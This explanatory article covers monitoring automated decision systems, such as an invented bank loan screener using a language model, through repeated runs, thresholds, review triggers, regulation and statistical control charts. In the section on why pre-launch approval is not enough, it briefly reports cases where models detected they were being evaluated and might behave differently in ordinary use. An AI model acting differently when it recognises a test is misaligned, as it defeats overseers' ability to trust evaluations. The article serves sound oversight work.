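# Thresholds and review triggers for automated decision systems compared over time

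## What it means to govern a system by comparing its runs

An automated decision system takes the facts of a case and returns a decision, or a recommendation that staff usually follow. Banks use these systems to screen loan applications, insurers to price policies, and public agencies to select benefit claims for inspection. Many are statistical models, such as a credit score that adds up weighted facts about an applicant. Newer ones contain a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to read documents and write answers. An organisation runs either kind repeatedly, so it can compare each set of results with earlier ones.

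An organisation that governs a system by comparing its runs must act on what the comparisons show. It keeps a record of results, decides in advance how large a change or how little evidence should trigger action, and names the person who must then act. People who see a poor result before they have agreed on a limit can usually find a reason to tolerate it. They may be right, but nobody can then tell whether the reason is good or just convenient.

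### The loop

Suppose a bank screens loan applications with an automated system (the example and its figures are invented). A vendor's language model extracts the amounts from each applicant's payslips and bank statements. A formula turns those amounts into a case score, and the system approves the loan if the case score reaches a fixed cut-off. Every week, the system also decides the same 200 old applications, for which experienced loan officers have already agreed on the right answers. It normally matches those answers on 180 of them, or 90%.

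The bank then works through seven steps, and the last leads back to the first.

1. The bank runs the system. A run is one complete execution over a defined set of cases, together with the record of its outputs. The 200 files form the reference set, a fixed collection of cases that the system decides afresh each time so that the runs stay comparable.
2. Staff store the outputs and summarise them in a score, here the share of decisions that match the agreed answers. Over eight weeks the system matches 184, 177, 181, 175, 183, 180, 186 and 174 files.
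3. Staff compare the newest run with the baseline, meaning the past level and spread of the score. The eight runs average 180 files (90%) and range from 174 (87%) to 186 (93%). In week nine the system matches only 166, or 83%.
4. They test the result against a threshold, a preset limit on movement in the score or on the quality of the evidence. The bank has put its limit at 170 files, or 85%, and week nine falls below it.
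5. The crossing sets off a trigger, the rule that links a crossed threshold to a named action by a named person. The head of credit models must open a post-run review within two working days. Such a review is a structured examination of whether the system changed, and why.
6. The bank acts on the findings. Suppose the vendor has released a new version of its language model, and the new version counts one-off bonuses as regular salary. The bank returns to the old version and sets up a gate, a point that a system or a new version may not pass until someone produces stated evidence. The vendor's next version must first complete two runs on the reference set without crossing the threshold.
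7. Staff decide whether the new run belongs in the baseline.

Carelessness in the seventh step can undo the rest. If the bank averages week nine in with the others, the baseline falls from 180 files to about 178.4, or 89.2%. One such drop hardly matters, but a bank that sets its threshold at a fixed distance below the baseline and averages in every bad run ends up with a threshold that no longer means what it did when the risk committee approved it. This gradual loosening, or change of meaning, is called threshold drift.

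The loop does not determine whether 85% is the right threshold. A threshold close to the baseline causes false alarms, where a trigger fires although the system has not changed, while one far from the baseline misses real changes. Engineers often express this trade-off as an average run length, the mean number of runs before an alarm, which should be long when the system has not changed and short after it has. With weekly runs, an average run length of 100 for an unchanged system means a false alarm roughly every two years, which most departments could tolerate. An average run length of five after a real change means that the system decides live applications wrongly for about five weeks before anyone has to review it.

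### Ordinary variation and findable causes

In the invented record, the score fell from 186 files in week seven to 174 in week eight, a drop of six percentage points. A manager who compares each week only with the one before would call a meeting. Across all eight weeks, 174 is at the bottom of the usual range, and the drop looked dramatic because week seven was unusually good.

Walter Shewhart, a physicist who worked on manufacturing quality at Western Electric and then at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, gave this problem its standard form. Any repeated process varies. Shewhart attributed some of the variation to chance causes, the many small influences that nobody can usefully separate, and the rest to assignable causes, which an engineer could find and remove, such as a worn tool or a bad batch of material. He devised the control chart, a plot of results over time with limits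 drawn on it, to show an engineer when a search for an assignable cause was likely to be worth the cost. Ordinary variation has causes too, but searching for them week by week costs more than it saves.

An organisation can dismiss a real fault because scores always vary slightly, or it can mistake normal variation for a fault and adjust the system. The second mistake does more than waste time. If the bank had moved its cut-off after week eight, it would have changed a system that had no fault, and every later run would have come from a different system than the one behind the baseline.

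How much ordinary variation to expect depends on how the system works. An unchanged scoring formula given the same inputs returns the same 200 answers every week. If even one answer changes, the bank hardly needs statistics to tell that the change has a findable cause, perhaps a software update or a corrupted file. The invented system fluctuates because its language model can read the same payslip slightly differently on different days, and a small difference can change the answer for a file whose case score is near the cut-off. Shewhart's distinction therefore matters more for systems that contain language models than for older statistical ones, at least where the organisation tests them on fixed cases.

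### Why approval before launch is not enough

The bank keeps testing the system after approving it partly because a single test, however thorough, yields one score and no spread. The bank needs several runs to establish a baseline and tell whether 87% next month would be normal.

The system and its surroundings also keep changing after approval. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which US bank regulators issued jointly in April 2026, lists changes in products, clients, data relevance and market conditions among the reasons to keep checking a model in use. For systems built on language models, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that tests before launch mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety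 of real use. The same input can also produce different outputs at different times. The report cites cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated, so those models may behave differently in ordinary use.

That last worry is also a problem for repeated comparison. A model that can recognise a test before launch might also recognise the same 200 files when it is given them every week.

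Repeated comparison also has a larger blind spot. It cannot reveal a change in the people who apply, because the reference set stays fixed to keep the runs comparable. If the share of self-employed applicants doubles and the system handles them badly, the score on the 200 old files stays at 90%. To catch that, the bank has to follow live cases and compare its decisions with what happened afterwards, which US regulators call outcomes analysis. In lending, the outcome is repayment or default. The bank can take months or years to learn it, and never learns it for applicants it turned away.

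Comparing runs also cannot show whether 90% accuracy was good enough in the first place. A system that gets 20 files in 200 wrong every week is steady, so a comparison of its runs will never raise an alarm about those 20. Before launch, the committee approving the system has to judge whether that error rate is acceptable, and for which applicants. Comparing runs afterwards shows whether the system in use is still the one the committee approved.

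### Three kinds of trigger

The bank needs a falling score to trigger a review. It also needs triggers for weak evidence and known events, because the score can look acceptable in both cases.

Score triggers respond to movement away from the baseline, and they are useful because they catch changes nobody announced. They should respond to rises as well as falls. If the invented system suddenly matched the agreed answers on 194 files, or 97%, the bank would have good reason to check whether those answers had entered the vendor's training data or whether the software that counts matches had broken.

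Evidence triggers respond to the quality of the data behind the score: whether the run is complete, the agreed answers are correct, the grading is reliable and the cases cover what they should. Suppose that 20 of the 200 files fail to load one week, and the system matches 162 of the remaining 180. Its score is 90%, and a dashboard would show a normal week. But the score on all 200 files could have been anywhere from 81%, well below the threshold, to 91%, so staff cannot tell from this run whether the system meets the threshold. A rule that requires them to repeat any run with more than, say, five missing files stops them from taking such a score as reassurance.

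Event triggers do not depend on a score. When the vendor announces a new version of its language model, the bank must test that version on the reference set before using it to decide live applications. A new loan product or a change in the cut-off could trigger the same test, as could a change in the panel of officers who agree on the answers, since that alters what the score measures. Event triggers prompt a review before any harm shows up in the data, but they work only if somebody knows about the event, and vendors do not always tell their customers what they have changed or when. Rao and colleagues record that one participant in the workshops behind the NIST report described the difficulty of "adapting to rapid releases from vendors".

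When applying the triggers, staff should check the evidence before they read the score, because an incomplete run can produce a false alarm or hide a real change. They should also do a separate run for any known event, outside the weekly schedule.

### What regulators require, and the numbers they leave open

Regulators can set thresholds themselves. The best-known example is the Basel Committee's framework for banks' market-risk models, which places each model in a coloured zone based on the number of days when losses exceeded its estimate. For automated decision systems in general, regulators have mostly asked for monitoring and let organisations choose the thresholds.

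In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued new guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is numbered SR 26-2 and replaces SR 11-7, the guidance banks had used since 2011. The agencies come closest to setting a trigger when they write that outcomes analysis may identify "persistent deviations outside of the banking organization's established performance thresholds", and that adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment of the model "may be warranted" as a result. They assume that a bank has thresholds, but they give no figures, no method for choosing them and no deadline for responding to a breach. They say that how often a bank should monitor a model depends on the nature of the model, the availability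 of new data and how much the bank relies on it.

The guidance also has little force of its own. The agencies write that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. They exclude generative and agentic AI (systems that produce text or other content, or carry out tasks in several steps on their own) because they consider these "novel and rapidly evolving". At the invented bank, the guidance would cover the scoring formula but not the language model that feeds it, although the language model is more likely to change without warning. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies tell banks to rely on their own risk management for the excluded part. The OCC's *Model Risk Management*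 (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced a coming request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

The Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), released as a draft on 24 June, has a different scope. It covers generative AI and even a spreadsheet calculator if a lender uses it to set loan rates. It is also more explicit about triggers. A lender should define its own threshold or criteria for a material change in a model, and a breach "should re-initiate the process for validation and approval". Validation should also take place at regular intervals, after any modification, and "on internal or external triggers". Lenders that depend on outside AI models should consider changes in behaviour caused by the provider's updates. The draft also includes something close to an evidence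 trigger. If a vendor does not disclose enough about its model, the lender should identify the resulting risks and take measures against them, such as limiting the model's use.

The Reserve Bank of India's (2026) draft sets numerical limits only for reporting deadlines and record retention. Validation reports should reach the board's risk committee or its delegate within three months, and a lender should keep retired models in its inventory for at least ten years. The lender decides how far a score may fall. As far as the public record shows, the draft is not yet binding. The bank took comments until 24 July, and its consultation page still presented the text as a draft in early September.

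The European Union has gone furthest in making monitoring a legal duty. Article 72 of its AI Act, as published in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect, document and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, and to use it to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds its own loan screener is therefore a provider. If it buys a finished one instead, the vendor has the monitoring duty and the bank would normally supply it with data. Financial institutions may build this monitoring into the systems they already run under financial services law, provided the protection is equivalent.

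The European Commission was originally due to set a binding template for the monitoring plan, with a list of required elements, by 2 February 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, removed that power. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. One reason the legislators give is that providers should be able to tailor monitoring to their own organisation. Article 72 therefore requires a provider to have a plan and to act on what it learns, but does not specify how large a change must be to call for action.

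The same regulation postponed the central rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Read literally, the postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and not the monitoring duty in Article 72, which is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, accordingly lists that duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for certain product-related systems. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check, so the duty has little practical effect until they apply. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the two later dates for incident reporting and the related duties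 of providers. For a loan screener, December 2027 is the sensible date to plan for.

The Act's exception for older systems works like an event trigger. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The European Union puts no figure on "significantly" either, and a provider that keeps no comparable runs from before and after a redesign will struggle to argue that the change was minor.

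Organisations might fill these gaps easily if there were an accepted method for choosing the numbers. Rao and colleagues found that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still "nascent" for AI systems in service. They drew on a review of 87 papers and three workshops in the spring of 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants asked for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger corrective action or a review once a baseline exists, and some did not know what to do after detecting an anomaly. Others said there were too few reliable answers to check a system's output against, a problem that leaves many real organisations worse off than the invented bank with its 200 agreed files.

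This is evidence about what practitioners know and lack, since Rao and colleagues collected views and did not test any monitoring method. They had mainly generative systems in mind, so their conclusion should not be extended to credit scoring, where banks have tracked model performance for decades. They also cite a suggestion by Kemell and colleagues that useful methods may already exist in research under other names. An obvious place to look is industrial quality control, where engineers have used Shewhart's charts for about a century.

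## Recording runs so that they can be compared

A control chart is useful only if its points are comparable. If the hypothetical bank's score falls from 90% to 83%, staff need to know what else differed between the two runs before they can attribute the drop to the system, so they must record each run's conditions along with its result. They also need to know how much the score varies between runs under the same conditions.

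### What a run record must hold

The table lists what the bank should store for every run on its 200 reference files. The last column gives an invented example of a mistake staff could make without that item.

| Item | What the bank stores | False conclusion without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The 200 files exactly as the system received them | The vendor's model has got worse (in fact, a new scanner blurred the payslips) |
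| System and model version | The version of the bank's own software and the full version name of the vendor's model | The fall is ordinary variation (the vendor replaced the model) |
| Prompt | The complete instructions to the language model | The vendor changed the model (a colleague shortened the instructions) |
| Settings | Every option sent with a request, and the limits on time and memory | The model can no longer read complicated payslips (somebody reduced the amount of reasoning it may do) |
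| Cut-off | The value in force, and each file's case score | The model now extracts higher incomes, so more files pass (the bank lowered the cut-off) |
| Grader version | The agreed answers and the program that counts matches | The system has improved (the officers revised five agreed answers) |
| Outputs | The extracted amounts and the decision for every file | Nothing has changed, because the score is still 90% (30 decisions differ) |
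| Time | The start and end of the run | A new version is worse (the bank tested it at the vendor's busiest hour) |

Customers often leave the prompt and the settings out of their records because the vendor chooses them. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. When engineers tested the instructions line by line, they found that the last addition caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. The changes did not affect the interface that other companies' software uses to call the models. A user who had recorded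 only the model's name would have concluded that the model itself had got worse.

An accurate version name is not always enough either. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server, although customers were asking for the same model throughout. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, 16% in the worst hour. The company's own tests missed it, partly because the company had relied too heavily on "noisy evaluations". The bank cannot record a fault that its vendor has not noticed, but if it has kept its outputs and times, it can check which runs the fault affected once the vendor publishes the dates.

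Records of live decisions also need to cover the model's output, the rules applied to it, the other systems involved and the human oversight. In *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, Solozobov (2026) compared more than 25 logging formats and found none that covered all four. He proposes one that does, though he has assessed it only in theory. It includes a field for human overrides, which the bank would be wise to copy. If the bank stores only final decisions and officers overrule the system more and more often, the record will increasingly reflect the officers' performance rather than the system's.

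The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and both providers and the organisations using the systems to keep the logs for at least six months. For loan screening, these duties have been postponed to December 2027. A bank that deletes its logs after six months cannot compare this December's applicants with last December's.

### The same files again, or live cases

When the system decides the same reference cases again, their difficulty cannot explain a change in the score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two exam candidates. If one scored 60% on last year's exam and the other scored 50% on this year's, last year's questions may have been easier. Microsoft's guide *Track quality over time* tells product teams to rerun the same prompts and to add harder cases once the old ones always pass. The bank should put harder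 cases in a new reference set with its own baseline, because swapping files in the old set would make new scores incomparable with earlier ones.

Live cases can show whether the system still suits the people who apply, but their mix changes from week to week. Suppose officers check live decisions each week and find that the system is right for 95% of salaried applicants and 75% of self-employed ones. If a quarter of the applicants are self-employed, the overall score is 90%. If half of them are, it drops to 85%, even though the system is as accurate for each group as before.

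The bank can adjust for this by calculating the score within each group and weighting the groups by their shares in the baseline period, here three quarters and one quarter. Statisticians call this direct standardisation. The adjusted score is 90% in both weeks.

A changing mix of applicants can also hide a real decline. Suppose accuracy for self-employed applicants falls to 65% in a week when only one applicant in ten is self-employed. The raw score rises to 92%, but the adjusted score falls to 87.5%.

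Adjustment works only for characteristics the bank records. It also makes the score depend heavily on small groups. In that last week the officers checked 40 self-employed applicants, so a single decision moved the group's score by 2.5 percentage points. For these reasons the reference set is better for detecting whether the system has changed, and the bank should keep the two scores separate, each with its own baseline.

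### Why an unchanged system gives different results

A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece and draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable piece, so in theory the same request always produces the same answer.

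Repeated runs of the same system can produce different scores, even with identical settings. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents, which use a language model to work through programming tasks in many steps. They ran the same 500 tasks ten times on each of 12 combinations of model, surrounding software and temperature. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Even at temperature 0, the standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) exceeded 1.5 points in some combinations. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the agents then followed different strategies.

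Other systems vary much less between runs. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs at temperature 0 over 1,540 questions, with the highest and lowest scores only 0.84 points (13 questions) apart. Answering a question usually takes fewer steps than repairing software, so a small difference has less chance to grow. The bank's model only extracts amounts from documents, so it should be closer to this case.

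Rounding explains part of the variation that remains at temperature 0. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can alter the last digit. If two possible next pieces of text are almost equally probable, that digit determines which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 hardware configurations, varying the type and number of processors and how many requests they handled at once. With a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 points on a set of maths competition problems and about 1 point on a different set of 500 maths problems. With a 32-bit format the variation almost disappeared, but a customer who rents access to a model can rarely choose the format.

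That customer also cannot control how busy the vendor's servers are. The servers process requests from many customers in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the calculations. Willison (2025), who writes about software and AI, quotes research by Thinking Machines Lab that identifies changing batch sizes as the main reason hosted models give different answers to the same request. The bank's score may therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service.

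A model's performance may depend on the time of day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variation in the average scores, and there was no lasting drift. They suspect server load but did not measure it, and one task on one model is narrow evidence. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) found the average performance of GPT-4.1 fairly stable over five days. Anthropic denies ever reducing quality because of demand or the time of day. The bank can still easily protect its comparison by starting every run at the same hour on the same weekday.

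Day-to-day swings of this kind make real changes hard to recognise. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, most of them daily, on about 100 everyday tasks from 17 to 31 August 2026. Scores varied enough to change the models' ranking, but no model showed a steady trend. In an earlier trial, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol dipped slightly from 26 to 27 July, and OpenAI announced changes to the model on 29 July. The two may be connected, but the August runs showed similar dips in models with no announced change, so the trial cannot establish whether they are.

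Computing resources matter too, especially for agents that run programs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent solves by typing commands into a computer. Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks, with the same surrounding software, under six resource settings. These ranged from a strict limit at the recommended amount, where the server stopped any task that exceeded it even for a moment, to no limit at all.

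The share of tasks that failed because of the infrastructure fell from 5.8% at the strictest setting to 2.1% at three times the recommended amount, and to 0.5% without a limit. The success rate hardly changed between the strictest setting and three times the recommended amount (p = 0.40, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 40% of the time). Most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, success rose by almost 4 percentage points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6, because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. Overall, success rose by 6 points from the strictest setting to no limit (p < 0.01).

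On SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks that need fewer resources, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts at each. Anthropic tested mainly its own models and does not give the number of runs behind the Terminal-Bench figures. But it held everything except the resources constant, so this is good evidence that resources alone can change a score. It also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because responses slow down when traffic is heavy, but it did not measure the effect.

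A bank whose model only reads documents would probably see smaller effects, but it also has time limits. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues counted any answer that took longer than five minutes as wrong, and one model exceeded that limit on 8% of attempts. The score alone did not distinguish slow answers from incorrect ones, so the bank should record the two separately.

Finally, the grader can add variation. When *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had a language model grade the same stored outputs three times, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.95 points.

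### How much a fixed set should vary

People often estimate the expected variation with the binomial formula, which gives the variance of a score as p(1 − p)/n, where p is the average score and n is the number of cases. For an average score of 90% on 200 files, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 2.1 percentage points, or 4.2 files.

When the bank draws 200 new cases at random each week, chance affects both which cases it draws and how the system decides them. Wang calls these two sources of variation data noise and prediction noise. The system's score on a reference set should vary less from week to week, because the cases stay the same and so add no data noise.

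To see how much less, let pᵢ be the probability that the system matches the agreed answer on file i. The result for that file is either 1 or 0, and its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This is zero for a file the system always gets right or always gets wrong, and highest for one it gets right half the time. If the files vary independently, the variances add up. The score is the number of matches divided by n, so its variance is

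Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n².

With p as the average of all the pᵢ, the same quantity equals

p(1 − p)/n − Σ (pᵢ − p)² / n².

The subtracted term is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative, and the variance on a fixed set is at most p(1 − p)/n. The variance reaches that value only if the system is equally likely to be right on every file. The invented reference sets below all have an expected score of 90%.

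| Make-up of the 200 files | Standard deviation of the score | Decisions expected to differ between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 right 90% of the time | 4.2 files (2.1 points) | 36 |
| 164 always right, 4 always wrong, 32 right half the time | 2.8 files (1.4 points) | 16 |
| 180 always right, 20 always wrong | 0 | 0 |

Real systems mostly resemble the middle row. For two of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, with average scores of 31.4% and 63.5%, the binomial formula gives standard deviations of 2.1 and 2.2 points, but the observed values were 1.0 and 1.1. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 99 programming problems to 16 models five times each with two different prompts. On average, a model either always solved or always failed about 80% of the problems. Pooling the five runs and applying the binomial formula gave a margin of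 error about twice as wide as it should have been for those 99 problems, but only about half as wide as it should have been for conclusions about new problems. They tested one kind of task at one temperature, so the factor of two will not hold everywhere. The bank can use the narrower margin to judge whether its system has changed, but not to claim that the system is 90% accurate for applicants in general.

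The bank can estimate its own variance from two runs on the same morning. The probability that file i gets different decisions in the two runs is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so half the number of changed decisions is an estimate of the variance, Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If 16 decisions differ, the estimated variance is 8 and the standard deviation is about 2.8 files.

The bank's eight weekly runs have a standard deviation of 4.3 files, slightly more than even the binomial formula predicts. Eight runs give only a rough estimate, so the difference could be chance, but it could also mean that the files do not vary independently. A busy server, for example, might affect many files in the same way in one week, which would add to the variance. The bank should therefore calculate its baseline spread from runs in different weeks and use the formula to check for a shared cause.

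### Counting the decisions that changed

Suppose the system processes the same 200 files in two runs and matches the agreed answers on 180 in the first and 172 in the second, a fall from 90% to 86%. A test that treats the runs as separate samples gives p ≈ 0.22, which is weak evidence of a change, but it doesn't account for the files being the same.

When staff compare the results file by file, they find that 168 were right both times and 16 were wrong both times. Another 12 went from right to wrong, and 4 from wrong to right. If the system has not changed, each file is as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, because both changes have probability pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The 16 changed files are then like 16 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of four heads or fewer is 2,517 in 65,536, or 3.8%. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.08, the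 result of the exact McNemar test. This is considerably stronger evidence of a change than the separate-samples test gave, though it still misses the conventional 5% level. It also depends on the files changing independently, which the bank's weekly record gives some reason to doubt.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired comparisons of language models. Wang shows that on a set of 164 programming problems, two models that solve about half must differ by roughly 11 points for a separate-samples test to find a significant difference. A paired test lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging several answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

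Pairing also produces a list of the files whose results changed. If 10 of the 12 new errors involve applicants with one-off bonuses, staff can start by checking how the system handles those bonuses, regardless of the p-value.

Some instability does not show in the score. Suppose 15 files go from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. The score is 180 both times, and the McNemar test detects no difference because the changes balance. Yet 30 applicants got a different decision depending on the day the system read their documents, almost twice as many as the 16 whose decisions differed between two runs on the same morning.

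A summary score can hide how much individual results vary between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five identical runs of a coding agent in which the overall index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, yet 16 of the 32 test points behind it passed in some runs and failed in others. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of its tasks in an average run, but they estimate that it would solve only 15.5% in all five of five attempts. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested systems that diagnose software faults. Replacing a weaker model with a stronger one raised the share of cases solved at least once in three attempts by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but the share solved in some attempts and not others fell from between 32% and 36% to 7% or 8%.

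The bank should therefore treat the number of changed decisions as a second score with its own baseline, and review unusually low counts as well as high ones. If no decisions change for several weeks, the vendor's servers may be returning stored answers from an earlier run.

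## How to tell whether a score has moved

The McNemar test compares two runs, but a bank that runs its system every week soon has dozens. If staff compare each run only with the one before, or with a single fixed threshold, they can miss a slow decline.

Suppose the invented system scores 89%, 88%, 87%, 88%, 86.5%, 87% and 86% over seven weeks. Every score is above the bank's threshold of 85%, and no weekly drop is larger than 1.5 points. But all seven scores are below the baseline of 90%, and an unchanged system should score above that baseline about half the time.

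Engineers have developed several charts for records like this one. Each chart signals when a result crosses one of its limits, which work as thresholds. The calculations below use a standard deviation of 2.12 points, which the binomial formula gives for 200 files at 90%. The bank's eight baseline runs varied by about the same amount.

### The Shewhart chart

Shewhart's original chart judges each run on its own. Staff draw a centre line at the baseline average, μ, and limits at

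μ ± 3σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the score when nothing has changed. The bank's limits are 90 ± 3 × 2.12, or 83.6% and 96.4%. Its lowest score is 86%, so the chart never signals.

Setting the limits at three standard deviations is a convention with a loose mathematical basis. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2023), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, explain that Shewhart relied on an inequality showing that at most about 11% of results from a stable process can fall outside these limits, whatever their distribution. If the results are normally distributed, only about 0.3% do. Shewhart thought the limits had to be justified by evidence from practice, not by a theorem alone.

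The version for proportions, called a p-chart, takes the standard deviation from the binomial formula. Its limits are

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the baseline proportion and n is the number of cases in the run. For the reference set n is always 200, so the limits stay the same. For live decisions they move. If officers check 400 decisions one week, the limits are 85.5% and 94.5%; if they check only 100, the limits are 81% and 99%. An accuracy of 83% would therefore signal in the first week but not in the second.

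Scores near 90% have more room to fall than to rise, which makes the p-chart slightly lopsided. A system with a constant 90% chance of matching the agreed answer on each of 200 files scores below the lower limit in about 0.29% of runs and above the upper limit in about 0.05%. Where results clearly depart from the normal distribution, Zwetsloot and colleagues advise setting the limits at suitable percentiles of the results' own distribution.

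A more serious problem is that the binomial formula can give the wrong spread for a fixed set of files. The alternative is an individuals chart, which treats each score as a single measurement and estimates σ from the runs themselves. The usual method divides the average size of the change between consecutive runs by 1.128. In the bank's eight baseline runs the average change is 6.6 files, so σ is about 5.8 files and the lower limit is 81.3%. The ordinary standard deviation of the same runs is 4.3 files, which puts the limit at 83.5%. The bank's score of 83% in week nine of its first record would signal under the second limit but not the first. The estimates differ because the baseline scores happened to zigzag, and eight runs are too few to tell which estimate is more accurate.

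### Rules for runs and trends

A Shewhart chart with only its outer limits does not use the order of the scores. In 1956 a Western Electric handbook added rules for suspicious patterns inside the limits, so that everyone in a factory would read a chart the same way. Lloyd Nelson published a longer list in 1984. The table applies both sets of rules to the bank's seven weeks.

| Pattern that signals | Source of the rule | The bank's series |
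|---|---|---|
| One score more than 3σ from the baseline | Both | No (none below 83.6%) |
| Two of three consecutive scores more than 2σ away, on the same side | Both | No (none below 85.8%) |
| Four of five consecutive scores more than 1σ away, on the same side | Both | Yes, in week seven (87%, 86.5%, 87% and 86% are below 87.9%) |
| Eight scores in a row on one side of the baseline (nine for Nelson) | Both | Not yet (seven so far) |
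| Six scores in a row, each higher or each lower than the last | Nelson | No (the longest such fall covers three scores) |
| Fourteen scores in a row that alternately rise and fall | Nelson | Too few runs |
| Fifteen scores in a row within 1σ of the baseline | Nelson | Too few runs |
| Eight scores in a row more than 1σ away, on both sides | Nelson | Too few runs |

The third rule therefore detects the decline that the outer limits miss. Assuming a normal distribution, an unchanged system would produce four such low scores in five runs only about 0.3% of the time. QI Macros' *What are the Western Electric Rules for Control Charts?* notes that under the two-out-of-three rule, the remaining score may lie anywhere. The same applies to the remaining score here, so the 88% in week four does not cancel the signal.

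When scores vary as much as the bank's, the rule for trends will rarely detect a gradual decline, because it requires six scores that each fall below the last. The bank's score fell over seven weeks, but it rose slightly in weeks four and six, and either rise is enough to break the sequence.

The rule about fifteen scores close to the baseline detects too little variation. For the bank, this could mean that the vendor is returning stored answers, or merely that the binomial formula has overstated the expected spread.

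Authorities also disagree about how many scores in a row on one side should count as a signal. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an open textbook, requires seven, which would give the bank a signal in week seven. Western Electric's rule requires eight and Nelson's requires nine, so the signal would come one or two weeks later. Any of the three is defensible, provided the bank chooses before seeing the scores. Adopting every rule would not avoid the choice, because each added rule brings more false alarms.

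### A moving average

Another way to find a small change is to average several runs, so that their ordinary variation partly cancels out. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which S. W. Roberts introduced in 1959, gives most weight to the newest score and steadily less to older ones. Its formula is

zᵢ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)zᵢ₋₁,

where xᵢ is the score in run i, zᵢ is the average after that run and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The starting value z₀ is the baseline. With λ = 0.2, the bank's first average is 0.2 × 89 + 0.8 × 90 = 89.8%, and its second is 0.2 × 88 + 0.8 × 89.8 = 89.4%. By week seven the seven new scores together carry 79% of the weight and the baseline carries the rest.

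The limits are

μ ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ⁱ]),

where L sets their width and is usually close to 3. The part in square brackets approaches 1 as runs accumulate. With λ = 0.2 and L = 3, the limits then settle at one standard deviation from the baseline, or 87.9% and 92.1% for the bank. They can be this narrow because the moving average varies only a third as much as a single score. In week seven it reaches 87.6% and signals.

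Some organisations use the settled limits from the start because they are simpler. Montana State University's course notes, *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, recommend the full formula for early runs. The settled limits can miss an early drop that the full formula would catch. At the bank, they would signal only if the first score fell below 79.4%, whereas the full formula would signal below 83.6%, as the Shewhart chart does.

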